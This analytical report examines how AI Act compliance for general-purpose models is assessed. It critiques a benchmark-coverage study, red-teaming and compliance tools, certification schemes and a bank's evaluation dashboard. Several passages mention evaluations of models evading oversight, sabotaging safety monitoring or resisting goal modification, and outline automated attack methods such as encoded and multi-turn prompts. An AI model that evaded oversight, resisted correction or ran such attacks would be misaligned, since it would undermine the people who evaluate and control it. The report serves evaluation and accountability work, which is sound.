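For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who chaired the drafting of the code had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

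The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of models with systemic risk, writes that these providers received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler adds that the office expects them either to have signed the code or to comply with its chapters in some other way. The code contains no benchmark score that would establish compliance, since each company defines its own risk tiers.

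### Which version of the code the study used

Prandi and colleagues used 13 capabilities (what a model can do, such as finding security holes) and 9 propensities (what it tends to do, such as hallucinate). The final code has 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. It adds the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and it lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate propensities. The study's lists probably come from the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025. They don't match the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which had only seven entries for capabilities.

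The split propensity makes little difference to the results, but the missing capability leaves a gap. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the code for hardly mentioning fundamental rights in its four compulsory risks. Bench-2-CoP's lists have no entry for these rights apart from discriminatory bias. Yet providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include threats to fundamental rights, according to the Commission's enforcement announcement as reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

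A more basic difficulty is that Prandi and colleagues describe the lists as characteristics that developers must evaluate, whereas the final code treats the listed items as potential sources of risk. A company uses them to work out what could go wrong, and must then evaluate each risk it identifies. It could therefore meet the code without a separate test for "adaptively learning new tasks", and having a benchmark for every item on both lists would not guarantee that it complied.

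### How a language model labelled the questions

The researchers searched public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies use. They then chose five of those benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions written by experts.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Questions counted |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 |
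| BBQ | Questions that probe for social stereotypes | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| Big Bench Hard | Tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 790 |
| Total | | 194,955 |

The MMLU figure of 115,700 questions looks wrong for this purpose. It is the size of the whole public download, which includes 99,842 practice questions from other sources for training models. The test that developers report has 14,042 questions. If the researchers used the download, about half of their corpus is questions that don't count toward MMLU scores.

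Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read every question and labelled it with the capabilities and propensities it tests, which could be several or none. Gemini was instructed to apply a label if the question tests the characteristic directly, if a correct answer requires it, or if the question's "main concern" relates to it. The last criterion is very generous. In one example from the instructions, a question about the effects of racial bias in hiring gets the label for discriminatory bias, but a model could write an excellent essay on that subject and still give lower ratings to applicants with foreign names.

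To check the labels, five researchers annotated a sample of 597 questions by hand, and the team compared Gemini's labels with theirs. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two labellers would produce by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If they agree in 90 per cent of cases and would agree in 60 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Gemini's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, higher than for the two other models the team tried. This is good agreement, though Gemini still missed about a quarter of the experts' capability labels.

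The check is much weaker for rare labels. Gemini found only 17 questions on CBRN capabilities in the whole corpus, so a sample of 597 would probably contain none of them. The kappa values are therefore little evidence of whether Gemini would recognise a question on nuclear material or on evading oversight. The experts also used the same criteria as Gemini, so their agreement with it doesn't show that the criteria were sensible. Two or more experts independently labelled a fifth of the sample, but Bench-2-CoP doesn't report how often they agreed with each other.

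### The results, and what "coverage" means

Hallucination was by far the most common label. The study's headline figure of 61.6 per cent is the average share of questions with that label across the six benchmarks. The shares range from 7 per cent in BBQ to 93 per cent in TruthfulQA. Unreliable performance averages 31.2 per cent and discriminatory bias 17.2 per cent. The averages for all categories add up to about 136 per cent because a question can have more than one label.

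Five of the 22 characteristics received no questions. Three are capabilities: evading human oversight, self-replicating or self-improving, and automating AI research. The other two are propensities to collude with other AI systems and to come into conflict with them. Autonomy received 5 questions, and offensive cyber capability received 31.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the characteristics under the code's four compulsory risks. The code doesn't say which characteristics belong to which risk, so they decided by discussing how each harm might arise. They divided the number of labels in each group by 194,955. The last column below shows how few of each group's labels concern the capability closest to the risk.

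| Systemic risk | Labels counted | Reported coverage | Labels for the closest capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN capabilities) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading human oversight) |

The 88.2 per cent for harmful manipulation comes from this sum:

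104,640 (hallucination) + 56,249 (bias) + 9,502 (multiple modalities) + 813 (misalignment) + 642 (manipulation) = 171,846

Questions about manipulation itself make up 0.33 per cent of the corpus. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, for example through personalised targeting over a long conversation. A wrong answer to an MMLU chemistry question does not fit that definition, but the question counts towards coverage of manipulation because a wrong answer can be taken for a hallucination. The bias questions count because the researchers reasoned that stereotypes could help a manipulator choose and influence targets. The code's second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a separate systemic risk. Had the drafters kept it, the bias questions would presumably have counted towards that risk instead, and coverage of manipulation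 would have dropped to 59 per cent with the same benchmarks.

The sum also counts labels rather than questions, so a question about both hallucination and bias counts twice. This double counting affects the result far less than the choice of what counts as manipulation. The counts for each benchmark imply that at least 156,864 different questions, or 80 per cent of the corpus, carry one or more of the five labels. If hallucination and bias were not counted as manipulation, the result would be below 6 per cent.

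The low figures have the same problem. Of the 844 labels for loss of control, 813 are for misalignment, and the researchers found that most of the questions with that label test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. In cyber offence, 1,353 of the 1,595 labels are for lawlessness, and the same 1,353 also count towards CBRN.

These percentages are shares of questions. Coverage more usually means the share of requirements that a suite addresses, and by that measure the six benchmarks cover 17 of the 22 characteristics, or 77 per cent, counting even autonomy, which has only five questions. A share of questions is a poor guide to how well anyone has tested for a danger, because it also depends on the number of questions about other subjects. Adding another 100,000 trivia questions would lower the coverage of cyber offence without removing a single cyber question. TruthfulQA makes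 up only 0.4 per cent of the corpus, but Prandi and colleagues consider it the most rigorous test of hallucination that they examined.

### Errors in the counts

Several totals in the paper are inconsistent. One table lists 104,640 questions on hallucination and another lists 106,680, while the two counts for bias are 56,249 and 55,831. The six benchmark counts for multiple modalities add up to 10,002, but the table gives 9,502. The total for propensities leaves out 1,867 labels from Humanity's Last Exam. These errors are too small to change the overall findings.

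One result from Humanity's Last Exam may be a larger error. Gemini labelled 1,852 of its 2,500 questions as tests of the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and also labelled 1,852 as tests of hallucination. Bench-2-CoP takes this as a sign that the exam prioritises harmful use, and praises it as forward-looking. But the exam consists largely of hard academic problems, so Gemini more likely attached the same set of labels to the same questions. Those doubtful labels supply more than half of the coverage reported for CBRN.

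### Dangerous-capability tests outside the six benchmarks

The zeros are probably right for these six benchmarks, because an exam question with a fixed answer can hardly show whether a model would hide its actions from the people supervising it. But Bench-2-CoP goes further, saying that there is no standardised way to detect such capabilities and that developers are "flying blind".

Part of the gap comes from the choice of benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP. The company documents reviewed for the paper showed OpenAI and Anthropic using tests from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, but the corpus doesn't include them. Bench-2-CoP also leaves out coding benchmarks, on the grounds that they have little direct relevance to safety. One of those, SWE-Bench, has models fix faults in real software, which seems more relevant to tool use and automated AI research than anything in CommonsenseQA.

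Some developers were already publishing results on the neglected dangers. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025), from the same month as the study, discusses deception, power-seeking and dual-use capabilities, with biology as the area of highest concern. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the code's rules on bringing out a model's full abilities. For instance, it recorded cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text the model could produce. Governments test for these capabilities too, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found improvement in some of those that a model would need to evade human control.

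Developers' reports from 2026, often called system cards, come closer to covering the categories where the study found no coverage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes tests that tempted the model to sabotage safety monitoring, which it did not do. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2: The System Card* (November 2026), Anthropic has built a test of whether its models try to protect their goals from further training. The code lists harmful resistance to goal modification as a propensity, and the six benchmarks had 15 questions in the category that includes it.

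Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised evaluations from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but object that these often confidential evaluations are not part of any standardised system of public accountability. This is a fair criticism of what the public can check, but it doesn't show that the companies fall short of the code, which calls for a detailed report to the AI Office and a public summary only where necessary. The study's more modest conclusion, that public benchmarks alone can't supply enough evidence of compliance with the code, is much better supported.

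Bench-2-CoP suggests either a single "CoP-Bench" with balanced coverage of the code's lists or a set of specialised tests for the worst gaps. The specialised tests seem the better idea. An equal number of questions per category would improve the coverage percentages, but testing for evasion of oversight requires a simulated workplace in which the model has something to hide from an overseer.

### Whether a covered requirement is measured

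A benchmark can also address a requirement without measuring it. The clearest case in the study is multiple modalities, which appears to be the best-covered capability, with 9,502 questions. Most of those questions only describe a picture or diagram in words, so a model that can't process images could answer them.

Researchers call the missing quality construct validity, meaning that a test measures what its name says it measures. The code requires internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere) and reproducibility. A text-only test labelled as image processing could give accurate, reproducible results without measuring image processing, and a reader who sees only the category and the score won't notice.

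Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), mostly from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, raised similar concerns in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks. The recurring problems include weak construct validity, poor documentation, test questions that leak into training data, and developers who game the results. The researchers also criticise the habit of testing a model once, in isolation and mostly on text, when people use it in long exchanges and together with other software.

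In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found frequent weaknesses in how the papers define what they measure, choose tasks and score answers. Only about 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. A company relying on the code's "similarly safe or safer" rule needs such estimates, because the rule allows a new model's score to exceed the old one's by no more than a negligible margin of error.

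Unreliable performance is another propensity with many questions, some 36,000, but Prandi and colleagues point out that none of the six benchmarks systematically tests whether a model gives the same answer at a later time or after a small change in wording. Asking each question once, in a single form, can't show how much worse a model does when it has to be right every time.

How much consistency matters depends on the requirement. A hospital that relies on a model needs to know how often it fails. A cyber attacker can keep trying until something works, so one success may be enough. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 20 per cent of independent attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, while the chance that it succeeds all five times is 0.03 per cent. A reader who took the model's benchmark score of 20 per cent for the chance that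 a persistent attacker gets through would greatly underestimate the danger.

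## Testing tools that report results by article of law

Some tools come with tests already matched to laws, so a company doesn't have to do the matching itself. One of the most popular is Promptfoo, open-source software for finding weaknesses in applications built on language models. It has sets of tests, called presets, for the EU AI Act, for a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI.

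OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, an independent company whose customers included more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, and that the open-source project would continue. Promptfoo's website now describes the company as part of OpenAI, according to ai-era's *Promptfoo*.

### How a Promptfoo scan works

A scan is a series of attacks on a working application, and Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes the steps. The user describes the application's purpose, and a language model then writes hostile prompts of the chosen types, such as attempts to extract personal data. The software disguises some of them, for instance by encoding the text or building up to the request over several turns. A language model grades each of the application's answers. Unless the user narrows the list, the report groups the results under every framework that Promptfoo supports,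 so one leaked phone number can count as a failure under the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework at once.

Unlike COMPL-AI, Promptfoo can test the whole application. It can log in as a patient, for example, and try to make a hospital's chatbot reveal another patient's records.

The default is only five prompts of each type, before the disguises. An application that fails one attack in ten would pass five independent attacks 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Users can raise the number. They can also write grading instructions that override the standard ones, which is often sensible, since an investment firm may want its chatbot to discuss funds by name. But a buyer who sees only the result can't tell how strict the grading was. An OpenAI model both writes the attacks and grades the answers unless the user chooses another. If the user keeps that default and the application also runs on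 an OpenAI model, the same company supplies both the model being tested and the model testing it.

### The case for automated scans

The makers of these tools justify them mainly by cost and timing. A developer can repeat a scan after every change, and a fault is cheaper to fix before release than after a customer finds it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a compliance assessment takes up to two and a half days, costs €7,500 per AI system and can make up 17 per cent of a project's total cost. The estimates date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, but the researchers' concern that such costs fall hardest on small firms is reasonable. A start-up without a compliance lawyer, which might otherwise not check its system at all, can run a free scan in an afternoon and learn that its hiring tool reveals applicants' home addresses.

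The tools also help companies keep records. The launch post for the EU AI Act Compliance Kit, another open-source tool, describes the alternative to using it as scattered spreadsheets, improvised reviews and surprises at release time. OpenAI expects Promptfoo's reports to help companies document their tests and track changes over time.

A third argument for these tools is that they test the system itself, while much compliance work only reviews documentation. *Closing the Verification Gap in the EU AI Act*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that companies still demonstrate compliance mainly through self-assessments and documentation, which authorities have no independent technical means to verify. That overstates the problem, because the Act gives authorities access to training data and, under certain conditions, source code. But a company can write convincing documentation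 for a system that behaves quite differently, whereas a test at least requires a running system.

These are good reasons to test early and often, but they don't depend on the legal headings. The start-up would have found its leak just as quickly under the heading "personal data".

### Three entries from the AI Act preset

Promptfoo's *EU AI Act* page assigns tests to the practices that Article 5 prohibits and to the high-risk uses in Annex III. Three of its entries look like this when set beside the law:

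| Entry | What the Act provides, and who is bound | Tests assigned | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring (Article 5) | Nobody may sell or use AI that scores people on their behaviour or character, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Misinformation; overreliance | The application didn't spread falsehoods or accept a user's false assumption |
| Real-time remote biometric identification (Article 5) | Law enforcement may not use it in public places, with narrow exceptions | Two kinds of personal data leak; privacy violations | The application didn't reveal personal data |
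| Employment (Annex III) | No duty by itself; the listing brings in Articles 9 to 15, which bind the provider | Imitation; personal data leak; overreliance | The application didn't impersonate anyone, reveal personal data or accept a false assumption |

A city's system for ranking residents by their behaviour could pass Promptfoo's social scoring tests by getting its facts right. In *Leveraging Promptfoo for EU AI Act Compliance*, a post on the company's blog, Sauter suggests a better test, which is to write a custom rule that the model must not give the user a social score and then try to make the model break it. This could catch a general chatbot that rates people on request, but it couldn't establish how anyone uses the rating, and the prohibition depends on that use.

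Promptfoo assigns three tests to the ban on police cameras that match faces in a crowd, but these cameras don't hold conversations, so the tests have nothing to attack. It assigns the same three tests to high-risk biometric identification systems, which companies may sell if they meet the requirements. A reader therefore can't tell from the results whether a use is banned or regulated.

Promptfoo's overreliance test checks whether the software accepts a false premise in a user's question. For hiring tools, Promptfoo describes the test as a way to "ensure human oversight in decisions", but Article 14 addresses the opposite problem, recruiters relying too much on the software. The nursing tool from earlier could correct every false premise while a recruiter accepts its ranking without reading a single application. The employment entry also lacks a bias test, although Promptfoo has tests for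 bias by age, disability, gender and race and uses them in its ISO/IEC 42001 preset.

The list of prohibited practices is also wrong. It includes identifying people in recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk rather than prohibited. It omits the bans on inferring emotions at work or school, predicting crimes from someone's personality, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping. Sauter's post mentions the first two of these bans, so the company knew of them.

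### Clauses that change before the test

NIST's framework is voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, so a company cannot breach it the way it can breach the AI Act. One of its four parts, Measure, consists of numbered items. Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* page gives its own versions of these items, several of which differ from the wording in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*.

NIST's item 2.4 is about monitoring the system's behaviour once it is in use, but Promptfoo describes it as regularly evaluating safety risks. Item 2.8 covers risks to transparency and accountability, but Promptfoo labels it privacy and data protection, and tests whether users can reach data they shouldn't see. A company could pass that test and file the result under 2.8 without anyone having looked at transparency.

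Promptfoo has tests for 20 of the 21 items it lists. Thirteen of the 20 rely at least partly on "excessive agency", a test of whether the application takes actions it has no authority to take. Nine, including staffing and documentation for tracking risks (3.1), use only that test and a misinformation test. At the default setting, the same ten original prompts therefore produce the results for all nine. Promptfoo tests fairness (2.11) with prompts that try to elicit harassment, hate speech and insults, so a polite lending chatbot that always offers women worse terms would pass.

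Promptfoo acknowledges that feedback from affected people (3.3) and the effects of improvements (4.3) need processes beyond automated testing, but its preset assigns tests to both. The preset omits item 1.3, which calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or staff who did not build the system. Of all the items, this is the most likely to reveal a poor mapping of tests to requirements. NIST also asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure (1.1), which would be a useful addition to any of these reports.

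A smaller tool, ai-blackteam, applies NIST's framework even more loosely. Its sample report gives a "PASS" for Govern, the part of the framework about an organisation's policies and responsibilities, because a Claude model blocked 165 of 174 attacks. The tool then averages its EU and NIST results into a single compliance score that developers can use to decide whether to release a product.

ISO/IEC 42001 fits this kind of testing even less well, because it sets requirements for an organisation's management system. Promptfoo's *ISO 42001* page divides the standard into seven "risk domains", such as fairness and security, and the tool attacks the application in each. The standard's first controls cover the company's AI policy, its assignment of roles, and how staff can report concerns. A chatbot's answers cannot show whether the company has such a reporting process.

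### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify handles the same standard more sensibly, because it matches controls on what a company does with checks on what a company does. *Crosswalk* (2024), from AI Verify's owner, the AI Verify Foundation, maps the standard's controls on roles and on the reporting of concerns to checks on accountability, and its controls on AI policy to a check on the organisation. According to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs its own benchmarks, the foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, the government agency for digital industries.

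AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* contains 106 process checks under eleven principles. Each check specifies a desired outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence to keep. Under transparency, for instance, a company should design a policy on what to tell consumers about its AI and keep the policy document as evidence. Separate software tests the AI system itself, so a good robustness score doesn't replace a missing policy.

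IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission launched AI Verify as a pilot in 2022. It became open source in 2023, and a revision in May 2025 extended it to generative AI. The crosswalk predates that revision, and some of its rows cite a twelfth section that the current overview doesn't list.

As with other checklists, a company can satisfy the process checks with a consumer policy that nobody follows. The company normally completes the checklist itself, although outside auditors can use it too. Policies alone cannot establish everything in the foundation's slogan, "Show Your AI Is Responsible, Safe, and Aligned with Global Standards".

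### Checkers that never run the AI system

The EU AI Act Compliance Kit assesses an AI system from a structured file the user fills in, without testing the model. The software reads this description, assigns a risk category and gives a status for each article it covers, according to the kit's documentation (EU AI Act Compliance Kit, 2026). The first version was complete in March. The kit's *Launch Evidence Pack (v0.1.0)* indicates that the code belongs to an individual developer's account, and no company or public body appears to back it.

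The best part of the EU AI Act Compliance Kit's design is the set of four statuses defined in its *EU AI Act Guide (Toolkit Mapping)*: "compliant", "non_compliant", "partial" and "not_assessed". If the file shows that a control is absent, the result is "non_compliant", but if evidence is missing, it should be "not_assessed". An untested article stays on the list as unfinished work, unlike in COMPL-AI's averages.

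The "compliant" status is harder to defend because it can be no more reliable than what the provider typed into the file. The kit checks Article 43 on conformity assessment but skips Article 9 on risk management and Article 12 on logging, so a hiring tool could be "compliant" under every article checked and still lack the risk management and logging the Act requires. The kit's default deadline of 24 months for the high-risk articles still follows the Act's original timetable.

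ArkForge is a commercial service that scans source code and offers a "Certified" plan for €99 a month. The example in its *EU AI Act · REST API* scans the library that programmers use to connect to OpenAI's models, labels the sector "finance" and returns a compliance score of "2/3". It's unclear what this score measures, because a connection library has no applicants, borrowers or intended purpose in the Act's sense. The result also cites Article 52(3) for the duty to mark AI-generated content, which is in Article 50 of the final Act.

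### Promises and disclaimers

Makers tend to put the strongest claim in the heading or next to the command that starts the scan, and the qualification further down.

| Tool | Claim | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, AI Act | "complete EU AI Act compliance testing" | Compliance "requires additional measures", such as documentation, human oversight and quality management |
| Promptfoo, NIST | Tests against "all NIST AI RMF measurement criteria" | Three items need other processes |
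| Promptfoo, ISO/IEC 42001 | "a comprehensive assessment of your AI management system's compliance" | Only that compliance is an ongoing process |
| EU AI Act Compliance Kit | "Automated EU AI Act (2024/1689) compliance checker" | "a technical mapping, not legal advice" |

The EU AI Act Compliance Kit makes its claim on its download page, which also promises "audit-ready reports". Its documentation rightly tells users to have lawyers validate the final decision. Promptfoo's qualification for the AI Act is also accurate, but it excludes most of what Articles 9 to 14 require, so "complete" means little. Disclaimers also don't help customers who receive only the exported report. Regulators can act on exaggerated claims for such tools. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission made accessiBe pay $1 million over claims about its automated web accessibility software.

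Failures can also mislead readers. *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on tests in which the non-profit Aithos put models through ten scenarios based on the AI Act and EU data protection law. According to Aithos, some models broke the law in up to 93 per cent of the scenarios tested. But a model has no legal duties, and a simulated customer can't suffer the harm that some of the Act's prohibitions require. The result is still a serious warning for a company about to deploy one of these models to customers.

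### Labels, certificates and insurance

Most scan results stay with the developer, but some test results now reach buyers and insurers in a simplified form that omits even more of the detail needed to interpret them.

MLCommons launched its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard, and the tested models get no advance access to the prompts or to the software that judges their answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). That makes it much harder to train for than a public test. For the first version's grades, MLCommons compared a model's number of unacceptable answers with those of some of the best small open models of the time. Such a relative grade can help a buyer choose between two vendors, but like a place on COMPL-AI's leaderboard, it doesn't show whether either product is safe enough.

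In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme based on AILuminate, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers would be able to take practice tests and then official ones, and a simple risk label would summarise the results for non-specialist buyers. MLCommons already encourages companies to use its benchmarks and labels when vetting vendors. It argues that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks the metrics needed to show that a model stays within acceptable risk thresholds. The standard does lack these metrics, but it covers how an organisation sets such thresholds and acts on them. A hospital could use the label as one input to that decision, but if it bought every product above a certain grade without further assessment, it would skip the process that the standard is meant to ensure. Google and Microsoft also sell models that the label would grade, so the independence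 of the official tests will matter.

AIUC-1 goes further and leads to a certificate. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for one of its own agents after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for false statements and malicious instructions hidden in the input. KPMG writes that AIUC-1 "operationalizes" the EU AI Act, among other frameworks, but the certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. Established certification firms have nonetheless adopted it, and BSI sells it as "credible, independent evidence" that agents are fit for business use.

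The certificate can also help a company get insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, used it to obtain a policy, according to LRQA, another certification firm. AgentInsured, a commercial site about such policies, says that this one dates from February 2026 and that the testing for an AIUC-1 audit involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. It says AIUC-1 policies cover, among other things, data leaks and losses from false statements, but warns that companies can't insure themselves against AI Act penalties. An insurer prices the claims it expects to pay, which can differ a lot from the harms that the law is meant to prevent. For example, if the nursing tool rejects mothers returning to work, most of them will never learn why, and few will claim.

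The security specialist Lenny Zeltser's main concern in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is who pays whom. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This is a real incentive that COMPL-AI's makers lack, but it applies only to agents that AIUC insures and losses that its policies cover.

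Vendors also choose their auditor and decide which agent to certify. Some of the safety and society requirements can be met with documents alone. Zeltser still considers the report useful evidence that someone tested the agent's specific controls, as long as the buyer checks which agent, model versions and data the audit covered and asks for AIUC's latest quarterly retest.

### Language models as judges of documents

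Much of the evidence for conformity is written, so some developers want language models to read it. Marino and colleagues built AIReg-Bench to measure how well the models do this. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems. The excerpts cover eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and five articles of the AI Act (9, 10, 12, 14 and 15). The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Three members of a six-person team of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers then rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

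Ten language models rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the annotators' median rating, with a weighted kappa of 0.863. Weighted kappa is a version of the agreement measure used in Bench-2-CoP that penalises large differences more. Gemini was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst, at 0.624, and was more lenient than the median on 65 excerpts and stricter on 2. Leniency is worse than strictness here because a provider under internal control already has a reason to approve its own file. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the annotators overall.

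Newer models would probably score higher, but it is hard to say what a higher score would mean, because the human ratings used as the reference are uncertain. The annotators' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers call this too low for strong conclusions. One annotator was consistently severe and another consistently generous. For one excerpt about risk management in credit scoring, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that also gave the excerpt a 1 would lose marks, even though courts have yet to interpret these articles and the low rating may turn out to be right.

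The annotators found the excerpts plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but each excerpt was a short text about a single article. In interviews with the researchers, compliance professionals described real assessments as long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documentation to score well with the model that will judge it. If a provider's file describes a weekly bias check that nobody carries out, a model that reads only the file will still credit the provider with the check.

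## A benchmark dashboard in a bank's approval process

VERA is an open-source dashboard that shows benchmark results to the people who decide whether a bank may deploy a language model. A team from BNP Paribas, a large French bank, and Dalhousie University in Canada built it on COMPL-AI's eighteen requirements, and the bank runs it on its own computers. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe how the bank approves models, give scores for four of them, and test whether people read results more accurately on the dashboard than in the raw files.

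A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool assesses it under internal control, so how its staff interpret the benchmark scores matters because they may be the only people who read them.

### Who runs the tests and who approves the model

At BNP Paribas, engineers run the tests, while the model's owner and business managers approve the deployment. Compliance or risk staff, known in banking as the second line of defence, supervise the process. Over a year of preparing these decisions, the team saw three recurring problems, which it attributes to this division of work.

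The first is access. Benchmark suites run from a command line, so an engineer runs them and brings a summary slide to the meeting, where the approvers cannot examine its numbers.

The second problem is that the scores come without links to the tests that produced them. When someone in one review asked which benchmarks a model's score of 0.50 for AI disclosure was based on, staff had to search a 209-line log for the ten relevant responses.

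The third is traceability. Staff write the release documents after the tests, and if engineers later repeat or update a run, the documents on file may no longer match it.

In VERA, a reviewer picks a model in a web browser, starts the tests and gets a score for each requirement. Clicking a score shows its benchmarks and an example of the model's answers, and the exported report identifies the run it came from. A manager who can read the model's replies about being an AI can judge much better whether 0.50 matters for the product than one who sees only a slide. But VERA, like COMPL-AI, tests the model by itself, so the manager still learns nothing about the rest of the product.

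### How VERA calculates the Trust Factor

The first thing a reviewer sees is a gauge called the Trust Factor. It is a weighted average of the scores for cyber resilience, toxicity, privacy and robustness, multiplied by 100. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the calculation in that order is:

0.35 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.750 + 0.20 × 0.728 + 0.20 × 1.000 = 0.664

The gauge therefore reads 66.4. The privacy and robustness scores in this sum are the same for all four models the team tested, and neither measures what its name suggests.

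VERA couldn't run the proper robustness test, which uses altered exam questions, here because the software serving the models doesn't report the model's probability for each possible next word. VERA ran a simpler check instead, and every model scored 1.000.

VERA's privacy test scans 230 short banking documents that the team generated and seeded with personal identifiers and contact details. The scan doesn't use the model, so any model would score 0.728. A bank could learn something about its own data by scanning that instead, but the result still wouldn't measure the model.

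Together, the two constants make up 0.346 of Llama's 0.664, or 52 per cent. The last column below omits them and rescales the other two weights, as VERA already does for requirements that a run doesn't cover.

| Model | Cyber resilience | Toxicity | Privacy | Robustness | Trust Factor | Without the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 66.4 | 53.1 |
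| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 58.9 | 40.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 66.4 | 53.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 67.0 | 54.0 |

The constants raise every model's result and make the models look more alike. The gap between Qwen and Mistral is 8 points with the constants and 13 without them.

Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the gauge "a navigational summary rather than a verdict". VERA marks the robustness row as a fallback and lists it above the healthy rows. They added the mark after a reviewer at the bank mistook a fallback score for a real measurement. But the gauge has no such mark, and the paper doesn't describe one for privacy, where the scan is working as designed.

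The gauge also leaves out bias and fairness. VERA has tests for both, but they don't count towards the Trust Factor, and the team didn't run them on these four models. This is a serious omission for a bank, because a model that suggested worse loan terms for women could have the same Trust Factor as one that treated everybody alike.

Some of the scores below the gauge are also easy to misread. Llama, Qwen and Gemma each score 0.800 for capabilities, which means that each passed VERA's internal threshold on four out of five benchmarks. A manager would probably think that each had answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

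### Weights and thresholds

VERA sorts results into three bands, with boundaries at 0.40 and 0.70. All four models fall in the middle, orange band. The boundaries are settings in VERA's catalogue file, and the AI Act has no equivalent. Quériaux and colleagues describe the boundaries as policy choices and say that the scores are not legal conclusions about conformity.

The weights are settings as well. In the first version they were part of the program, so every dispute over a weight meant a new software release. Now staff can change them in a file, and VERA records the weights used in each run.

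Changing the weights can move a model into another band. If the bank swapped the weights for cyber resilience and robustness, Llama's Trust Factor would rise from 66.4 to 75.8, and the gauge would turn green because of a check that every model passes. An auditor could find the change in the run's records, but would have to know to look for it.

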